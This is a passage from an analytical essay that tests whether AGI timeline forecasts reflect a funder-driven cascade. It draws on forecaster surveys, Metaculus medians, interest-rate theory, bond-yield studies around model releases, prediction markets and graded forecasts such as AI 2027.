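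LEAP's changes over time are easier to interpret. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved. The superforecasters, who were the sceptics in 2022, moved most. On one near-term question, they now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. That question uses METR's measure, so the panel and the funders are relying partly on the same curve.

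### People who choose to forecast AI

Metaculus users are not sampled but choose the questions that interest them, and they can normally see the other users' median before they answer. 80,000 Hours thinks the people who forecast AGI there are unusually interested in AI, and Bouchard describes the site as heavily used by effective altruists and LessWrong readers. Metaculus might therefore seem the check most likely to reflect what funders and grantees already believe.

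Over the past year, it did the opposite. The site has two main questions. One is about a "weakly general" AI system, and the other has harder criteria, four conditions that include skill with robots. Hadshar's figures for October 2022 and Metaculus's later medians give this history:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| January 2025 | No figure found | 2031 |
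| August 2025 | April 2027 | No figure found |
| February 2026 | No figure found | 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the platform's median date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later, so after eleven months it was about twenty-five months away instead of twenty. In the same year, Berger admitted that people with short timelines had predicted better than he had, and his foundation, Coefficient Giving, greatly increased its AI grants. The foundation had paid for much of the platform, but the users' forecasts still moved away from its view.

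The change may be partly due to the criteria. A system meets them only if somebody runs the tests, and a company with a very capable model may have no reason to. The tournament's four-test question had the same problem. One team doubted that anyone would build a system with exactly those four abilities, and another worried that researchers might lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecast date can therefore move later even while AI improves. Todd also points out that the harder question is too strict in requiring robotics and too lax in not requiring the ability to work on a long project or have new scientific ideas. The medians are thus poor evidence about when AI will transform the economy, but they do count against the idea that everyone near the funder simply gets more alarmed together.

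Samotsvety's forecasters gave much shorter timelines than the tournament's superforecasters. According to Hadshar, in January 2023 they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Todd reports their 2030 figure as about 28%. The two also differ on how AGI was defined, since Todd lists Samotsvety under the same four conditions as Metaculus, while Hadshar quotes a single test, in which a system must be indistinguishable from a person in the top 5% who can consult experts.

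Samotsvety's membership limits its value as a check on the AI safety community. Todd notes that its members are selected for thinking that AI matters, and Lifland's work on *AI 2027* ties the group to that community. Epoch AI's review also gave Samotsvety's forecast heavy weight, so comparing the two partly compares Samotsvety with itself.

Shared reading is a problem for surveys of the AI safety community. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* questioned people attending an event, and its organiser acknowledged that some had answered after reading the event's memos. The organiser doubted that the memos had influenced them strongly, because many would have thought about the questions before. That is likely, but it also means they had probably been reading each other's work for years. Surveys like this are a good record of what the field believes, but they can't independently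 check those beliefs.

### Different dates for different things

Definitions limit what anyone can conclude from putting these forecasts next to one another.

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Published researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
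| Superforecasters in the tournament (Hadshar) | October 2022 | One system passes four tests | 2060 |
| LEAP's experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in all desk work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP's superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Same as above | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
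| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system meets four conditions, including robotics | October 2032 |

The published researchers were asked about every task, including physical work, and their median date was 2042. LEAP's experts were asked a year and a half later, when AI was much better, and their target was easier because it left out physical work, yet their median date was 2050. Taken literally, the two groups disagree by more than eight years, because the easier target should be reached sooner. Perhaps the economists and policy researchers on LEAP's panel expect slower progress than people who build AI, or perhaps the published researchers answered a short question more loosely than the panel answered a long one. The medians alone don't show whether either explanation is right.

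A median also doesn't show how far people disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that in 2025 one quarter of LEAP's experts put an 81% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter put 30% on it. The review also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. A slightly different membership could have moved any of these groups' medians ten years earlier or later.

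Under a looser definition, AGI may already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews of 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so two thirds put its arrival no later than 2031. But 52.4% thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held that belief while also saying that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The poll is small and its respondents may not be typical, so it is better evidence of how researchers use the word "AGI" than of how close the technology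 is.

Comparing each source with its own earlier answers avoids much of this. The researchers' date for all tasks became earlier with each new survey, and LEAP's panellists raised their estimates of AI's impact. Metaculus's dates became earlier until 2025 and then somewhat later. Only LEAP and Metaculus cover the past year, and their forecasts moved in opposite directions over that time.

### Shared money and unwelcome answers

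The same foundation funds three of the four sources, but the funding seems to have produced little agreement, if any. Two of the three have published forecasts that contradict the foundation's views. The tournament's superforecasters gave later dates than the foundation's analysts, and the foundation went on to fund more of the organisers' work. Metaculus users moved their forecasts later while the foundation's leaders were growing more alarmed.

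If a panel leans towards its funder's view, a later date than the funder's deserves extra weight and agreement deserves less. Suppose an unbiased panel would give a later date 70% of the time if AGI is far off and 30% of the time if AGI is near. A later date from that panel multiplies the odds that AGI is far off by about 2.3, and agreement multiplies the odds that it is near by the same amount. A panel that leans towards its funder might give later dates only 40% and 10% of the time. A later date then multiplies the odds that AGI is far off by 4, while agreement multiplies the odds that it is near by only 1.5. The weighting would reverse if, as Yudkowsky suspected, the foundation welcomed dissent from sceptics and the panel sensed this, because the panel would then give later dates too easily.

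The researchers' surveys are the strongest independent evidence, because most respondents have no tie to the funder and probably have not read its forecasts, and nobody chose them for their views on AGI. Their predicted date barely moved after the funder published its forecast, then moved sharply after the public could use ChatGPT, which supports the common-cause explanation. This change is more informative than the date itself, whether 2042 or 2098, which depends too much on the wording of the question to confirm anybody's timeline. The latest answers are also nearly two years old, so they can't show whether the alarm of 2026 is justified. LEAP and Metaculus are better evidence for that year, but Coefficient Giving has funded both, and they point in different directions.

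## What do interest rates and other market prices say?

Unlike survey respondents, traders lose money if their forecasts are wrong. A trader who spots an error in a price can profit by betting against it, which pushes the price towards the right value. The pension funds, insurers and central banks that hold much of the world's government debt mostly have no tie to AI safety funders, and few of their staff are likely to have read a grantee's appeal. If their trades implied that transformative AI was close, a funder would have confirmation from people it had neither paid nor selected.

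Few prices refer to AGI directly, so using them to check AI timelines requires a theory of how beliefs about AI would affect prices. The best-developed theory concerns interest rates.

### Why AI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. Their paper is the interest-rate essay that won a prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, and the foundation put a copy on its website.

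An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save now. People who expect to be dead next year have even less reason. If enough people expect either outcome, they save less and borrow more, and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract the remaining savings.

A one-year example shows how large the effect could be. Assume logarithmic utility, which means that a person who spends twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. Assume also that people are slightly impatient, and value next year's satisfaction 1% less than this year's. If everyone is certain to spend 2% more next year, a dollar will then be worth 1/1.02 as much to them, and impatience shrinks that by a further 1/1.01. Lending a dollar is just worthwhile if the borrower repays 1.02 × 1.01 = 1.03 dollars, so the real interest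 rate is 3%. Economists summarise this as

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is expected growth in spending, and *σ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, *σ* is 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that AI makes the economy grow by 30% next year, and otherwise it grows by 2%. A dollar next year will be worth 1/1.3 as much if there is a boom and 1/1.02 as much if there isn't, which averages 0.959 after weighting by probability. The lender needs 1.01 / 0.959 dollars back for each dollar lent, so the rate is 5.3%, or about 5.5% if growth compounds continuously. If the boom were certain, the rate would be 31%. In the inflation-linked bond data that Chow and colleagues used, real rates never exceeded 5%.

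A risk of extinction raises interest rates by making people less willing to wait for repayment. If there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to collect a debt, a lender who would otherwise accept 3% needs 1.03 / 0.99 for each dollar lent, or a rate of about 4%. Expecting AI to go well and expecting it to kill everyone both push rates up, so rates can be evidence about AI timelines even if an observer doesn't know which outcome investors expect.

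Actual rates were low. The 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% during 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%, so the buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. Chow and colleagues put Cotra's 2020 probabilities into a standard growth model, which implied much higher rates. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or investors were making a mistake worth at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. If investors were mistaken, a philanthropist who believed in short timelines could borrow cheaply and spend the money at once.

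### Does expected growth really move rates?

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth, using professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. In separate data from four countries, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

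The evidence supports the direction of the effect but only weakly supports the size that the AI argument needs. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. To reduce noise, the main regressions left out cases where forecasters had changed their growth forecast by more than half a point between surveys. A jump in growth from 2% to 30% is more than fifty times as large as any change those regressions included. With *σ* at about 0.5 instead of 1, a 10% chance of the boom would raise the one-year rate by about 1.2 points instead of 2.3.

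The evidence on extinction is indirect. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened people's lives also led them to save more. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases show that people invest less when they expect to die young, but the researchers found almost no evidence on how interest rates respond to a threat to everyone.

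The theory also has exceptions, several of which Chow and colleagues acknowledge. If AI produces goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, people might value extra money as much as ever even after becoming much richer, and would then have good reason to save for those goods. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours would see no reason to save less if everyone got richer together. And if AI made the future much more uncertain, people might save more as a precaution, which would lower rates.

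### What bond yields did when new models came out

A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. The level of yields depends on many things, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields changed around dates when investors learned something about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds for up to 30 trading days before and after each release.

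Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real dates with random ones from the same years, 5,000 times. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, random dates produced changes this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. In the longer window the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

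The study then split the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, whose users forecast without real money. Their median date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, which seemed to be good news about the pace of progress. In the shorter window, random dates matched that fall less than 1% of the time. Yields on 10- to 20-year bonds also tended to fall more in that window when the Metaculus date moved earlier by more, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. In the longer window the correlation was weak and could easily have been chance.

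If the result holds, it is some of the best evidence for a common cause in the debate about timelines. Coefficient Giving has funded Metaculus but not the bond market, yet Metaculus forecasts and bond yields moved together in the weeks when new models appeared. Bond traders are unlikely to have been copying Metaculus users, so both were probably reacting to the models or to news about them. But the result rests on only 30 releases, 16 of them in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Leaks from outsiders who test models early could explain part of that, but two or three weeks is a long time for a leak, and unrelated economic news could have contributed.

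The fall is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. In a simple version of their kind of model, each release would have lowered investors' forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI made investors this much more pessimistic about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

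A Marginal Revolution post about an earlier version of the study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answered the title's question "No" based on a fall in yields. The 2026 version concludes from the same fall that investors do seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because model releases move the prices of assets not directly related to AI.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

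Economists have since proposed several reasons why investors who expect AI to speed up growth might still accept lower yields. Caleb Maresca's explanation, from a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), depends on who receives the gains. If AI replaces most human labour, shareholders get richer, while workers fear for their wages and put more into safe bonds. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

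Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a rich minority that wanted to save less would dominate the market. Maresca's result depends on the newly rich holding mostly shares while other people set the price of safe bonds. The disagreement is therefore about whose savings determine the safe rate, and data on who buys bonds could help to settle it. In the model in Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rise instead, because people race to own wealth before AI arrives.

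In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron offered an explanation based on government finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than public spending, so the government can repay its debt more easily and lenders accept a lower yield. They calculated that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. Around 17 model releases, they reported, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. By their figures, that corresponds to only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release. A change that small would mean traders had become slightly more optimistic about productivity, but were nowhere near expecting a new industrial revolution.

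Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the explanation that AI news made US debt safer. If it had, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no clear pattern. They were more open to the possibility that AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and put part of it into bonds.

The economist Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell after companies released closed models, which they keep on their own servers, but rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A theory in which all AI progress moves yields in one direction cannot explain both results. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's focus on who benefits, but that is a guess.

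Some professional investors have changed their minds as a result. The asset manager PIMCO cited Andrews and Farboodi when it suggested that AI might lower interest rates over the medium term even if it raises growth later. If economists and fund managers can't agree on whether AI will raise or lower rates, low rates are much weaker evidence for long timelines than they appeared in 2023.

### Why yields are high in 2026

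Long-term yields have risen a good deal since the end of 2022. In May, the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007 (Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026)). Long-term yields were still at multiyear highs in early September (MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026)).

These are nominal yields, which include compensation for expected inflation, but the AI argument is about real rates. If investors expect 2.5% inflation, for example, a 30-year bond that yields 5% pays a real rate of only about 2.5%. That is less than the 3% in the example where growth is certain to be 2% and there is no AI boom.

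The rise has more ordinary explanations, though someone who expected transformative AI soon might still point to it. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* put the US budget deficit at almost $2 trillion a year, and the government has to offer attractive yields to borrow that much. Reuters also cited fears of inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that investors no longer pay as much for the safety of US government bonds, and sell them in response to bad fiscal news.

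Borrowing for AI also contributes to higher yields, because more bonds compete for the same savings. According to Morgan Stanley, technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets worldwide by early June. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that highly rated borrowing for AI could add about an eighth as much long-term debt to the market in 2026 as the Treasury issues, adjusted for maturity. But MSCI pointed out that investors had begun to treat the bonds of some big technology companies as ordinary corporate debt, so those bonds compete less directly with government bonds.

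This borrowing is some evidence of what companies and their lenders believe, but it isn't the mechanism that Chow and colleagues described. A company will borrow for a data centre if it expects customers to pay for the computing, even if it doesn't think that anyone will soon get 30% richer each year or that humanity might end.

### Share prices and options

The boom in AI companies' shares is the most visible market evidence about AI timelines, and the easiest to misread. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, investors want a return of 8% a year, and they expect its profits to grow by 4% a year. It needs annual profits of about $40 billion, which it could earn by selling a useful assistant to 100 million people for $50 a month and keeping two thirds of the revenue. But investors would also pay $1 trillion for a company with a 5% chance of being worth $20 trillion and a 95% chance of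 being worth nothing. The same valuation could therefore reflect investors' confidence in an ordinary product or their belief in a small chance of AGI.

Even a correct forecast of AGI might not show up in share prices. Chow and colleagues pointed out that shares are worthless if AI kills everyone, that a government might seize a company that built AGI, and that the company that builds it may not be listed on any stock exchange. Higher interest rates also make future profits worth less today. If growth rises by one percentage point but the return investors require rises by two, a share priced at 25 times its annual profit (a 7% return less 3% growth) drops to 20 times (9% less 4%). Share prices might therefore be lower when investors are sure of rapid growth.

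*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests comparing companies instead. If investors expected AGI, companies that it could replace should lose value, while those that it needs, such as chipmakers, should gain. This is a better test than the overall level of the market, though narrow AI that automates some office work would produce the same pattern. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor the stock of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, moved consistently around model releases, even though bond yields did.

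Option prices may reflect probabilities more directly, but they are limited evidence about AI timelines. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so an option to buy at twice today's price has value only if investors see a chance that the share will more than double. But a bubble or an ordinary boom could also double the share price, and most listed options expire within about three years, so they are evidence about only the very shortest timelines.

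Option prices also understate the chance of a boom, as do the prices of any asset that pays off in one. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that the economy grows by 30% a year for the next five years, and otherwise expect 2% growth. After such a boom people would be about 3.7 times richer, so with logarithmic utility a dollar would be worth just over a quarter of what it is worth now. Someone who calculated probabilities from option prices as though a dollar were worth the same in every case would get about 3% instead of 10%.

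### Real money on AGI itself

On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people can trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens. Interpreting the price of a contract on AGI doesn't require the theory needed to interpret interest rates, and traders who are wrong lose money, unlike Metaculus users. But the price can differ a good deal from the probability of the event.

Traders tie up their money until the contract pays. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within four years, and safe bonds pay 4% a year. If the contract costs 10 cents, a sceptic who thinks the true chance is 2% can bet against it for 90 cents and will almost certainly get a dollar back. That return is only 2.7% a year, so she would do better with bonds unless the exchange pays interest on her stake. Prices for unlikely, distant events can therefore stay too high for years. Interest also limits what an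 optimist will pay. If he thinks the chance is 50%, he should pay no more than about 43 cents, because he could put the money in bonds instead.

The wording of a contract matters just as much. If a contract pays when a named company announces that it has achieved AGI, its price is a forecast of the announcement, which the company may have commercial reasons to make early or avoid. A contract that depends on a list of tests has the same problem as Metaculus, because somebody must run the tests. The Cybernews poll showed that some researchers think AGI already exists, so traders could disagree about whether a vague contract should already have paid, and its price would not be a clear forecast.

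The more money people trade in a market, the more expertise it can attract. If people have staked only $50,000 on a contract, one enthusiast with a few thousand dollars can move the price, and a professional who corrects it earns too little to pay for a week's research. The traders may then be much like the people who already forecast AI for fun, and the price would add little to what Metaculus provides.

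### Can traders be wrong for years?

A minority of investors can move a price if they have enough money, so the efficient market hypothesis doesn't require every investor to think about AGI. Chow and colleagues argued that the potential profit is large enough to attract such a minority. If a 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at the end yields 1.6%, a rise of one percentage point in the yield cuts the bond's price by about a quarter. Someone who bets on higher rates profits from that fall as soon as other investors come to agree.

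This also answers the objection that money will be worthless after AGI because everyone will be either rich or dead. Traders can profit before AGI if other people start expecting it while money still matters. The reply is weaker if AI progress is so sudden that hardly anyone changes their mind in time, or if traders doubt that others will ever be persuaded.

But a fund manager who bets on rising rates because of AI may have to explain losses to clients for years, and the clients may leave before events prove her right. Few institutions let their staff make such bets on a scale that would move a market as large as the one for US government debt. Prices could be wrong for these reasons, but that isn't evidence that they are.

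The record since 2022 doesn't settle who was right. Anybody who read *AGI and the EMH* in early 2023 and bet on higher Treasury yields would probably have made money by May 2026. But deficits, inflation and company borrowing seem to have caused much of the rise in yields, so the profit wouldn't show that the bettor was right about AI.

Traders can also copy one another, and they read the same newspapers and hear the same company leaders, so Berger's worry about bubbles applies to them too. The simple cascade model fits markets less well, because prices, like median years, can move in small steps. But investors who rely on the same sources can still all overpay.

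Bond traders, at least, don't seem to share the alarm that spread among funders and grantees. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. But a structural model by Wachter and Wachter, which Andrews and Farboodi cite, finds that big technology companies' spending on AI implies high expected economic growth, though with great uncertainty. Bond traders and the companies building data centres may simply disagree about growth.

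### What the prices can rule out

How much a low interest rate rules out depends on how likely investors would have to think an AI boom is before rates rose noticeably. Suppose the economy will grow by 2% a year for five years, after which there is some chance that AI raises growth to 30% a year for the next five. The table shows the ten-year real interest rate the model predicts in this case, first with logarithmic utility and then with rates about half as sensitive to growth, which is closer to what Chow and colleagues measured.

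| Chance of 30% growth, starting in five years | Ten-year real rate, logarithmic utility | Ten-year real rate, half as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 16.3% | 8.4% |

If bond investors generally thought this boom was certain, the real interest rate would be far above anything in the inflation-linked data, and even if they gave it a 50% chance, the increase would be obvious. A 10% chance would raise the rate by only 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, which a change in the budget deficit or demand for safe assets could easily hide. Low real rates are therefore strong evidence that most investors don't expect explosive, widely shared growth within a decade, but they are compatible with investors giving it a 10% chance.

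Interest rates also don't rule out a slower or more unequal transformation. AI could do most office work by 2032 and raise growth to 5%, or it could enrich shareholders while workers put their savings into bonds, and rates would not have to rise much in either case. Someone who expects one of those futures can accept current bond prices. A funder who gives even odds to 30% growth starting in five years has to explain why traders have passed up such large profits. Finding more worried grantees would not help explain that unless they knew something about AI that the traders didn't.

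## Do the forecasters' errors look like the product of a cascade?

Nobody can check AGI forecasts yet, but enough of the forecasters' nearer-term predictions have resolved to show what kinds of mistakes they make. If timelines spread as a cascade, most forecasters should err in the same direction, their disagreements should shrink, and they should revise their dates after someone respected speaks. If AI progress moved the timelines, forecasters should revise their dates, sometimes to later ones, after new models and measurements appear, and outsiders should revise theirs too.

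Forecasters who have never met can make the same mistake, so errors in one direction don't prove copying. A long run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious. Someone who expects to shorten her timeline next year should shorten it now, so a forecaster who uses all the evidence can't predict the direction of her next revision. The main exception is that forecast dates move later as time passes without AGI. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, her median stays about six and a half years away, so each year without AGI moves her date a year later.

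### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute graded the 38 with known answers in a September 2025 report. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
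| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The 2.3% lies between the 1% that Yudkowsky remembered and the 5% that another commenter read from the tournament's data. The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress on all four questions. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But language models improved at many things at once, so the four misses are closer to one surprise than to four.

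The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A general habit of expecting little change therefore can't explain the errors on AI. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may come from optimism about their own subject.

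The experts were more accurate on AI, as Berger mentioned in his letter, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament.

Other results count against heavy copying inside the tournament. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If everyone had copied the same few people, the median would have been no better than those people's own forecasts. But the median did not clearly beat a simple rule that extended each current trend, and individual forecasters did worse than that rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours extrapolation, but the result still gives some support to funders and grantees who now extend trend lines, at least for the next few years.

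### Grading *AI 2027*

The best-known forecasters with short timelines made the opposite mistake in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In their scenario, *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. This takeoff starts about 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, it would start after 32 months, at the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their estimate to mid-2028.

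They found errors in both directions:

- **Coding tests.** *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
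- **Research speed.** AI sped up software research at AI companies less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025.

The overall grade depends on debatable choices. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a pace of 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. For METR's time horizon, the pace is either 104% or 66% of the prediction, because the graph they originally shared contained an error. A critique on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% comes mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which only indirectly reflect what AI can do in practice. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grading, the speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's creators replied that AI companies' revenue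 had since overtaken the prediction.

The grade has since risen. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace now looked more like 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%, which would start the takeoff between March and October 2027 if nothing slowed progress. People who grade their own scenario have a reason to be generous, but a charity that wanted to sound urgent probably wouldn't have announced in February that progress was a third slower than its famous forecast.

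Other short-timeline forecasts have similar records. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It judges that the essay was wrong to expect secret methods to give American companies a lasting lead, finds that AI revenue is meaningfully lower than the essay sketched, and leaves the AGI prediction open. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half. Epoch AI staff and the AI Futures Project analysed that survey together in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which is a useful record but not an outside check on either group.

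The field has therefore not erred in one direction. The tournament's forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The short-timeline camp expected too much progress for 2025, though it also underestimated at least one thing.

### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027*, and he had moved it to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His and Lifland's timelines grew longer over the rest of 2025. When the AI Futures Project published a new model on December 31, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Both dates are for the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

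Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, also moved to later dates that year. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had earlier seemed quite plausible. It also considered raising the probability of automation by 2033, since the METR trend had held, but found the case for that weaker. A grantee that only wanted to please an increasingly worried funder would have had no reason to publish this.

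Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo's median now mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. They gave four reasons. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measure, and they had added data from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

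Only that last reason is purely a judgement. Cutting the requirement to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at one doubling every four months. Kokotajlo's date moved by about eighteen months, so in a simple extrapolation roughly a third of the change came from his impression of one model and the rest from measurements.

The two most cited measures changed as follows. The time horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the one for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the index scores from Epoch AI.

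| Model | Date | METR's 50% time horizon | Epoch's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
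| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None found | 167 |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 the horizon grew by about half in three and a half months, and over the next two and a half months it more than doubled. So the forecasters moved their dates later during a slow period and earlier after a jump, which is what we would expect from a common cause. These periods are too short to be strong evidence, though. In March METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to a quarter. It also warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the curve stopped being informative around the time funders and forecasters became most alarmed.

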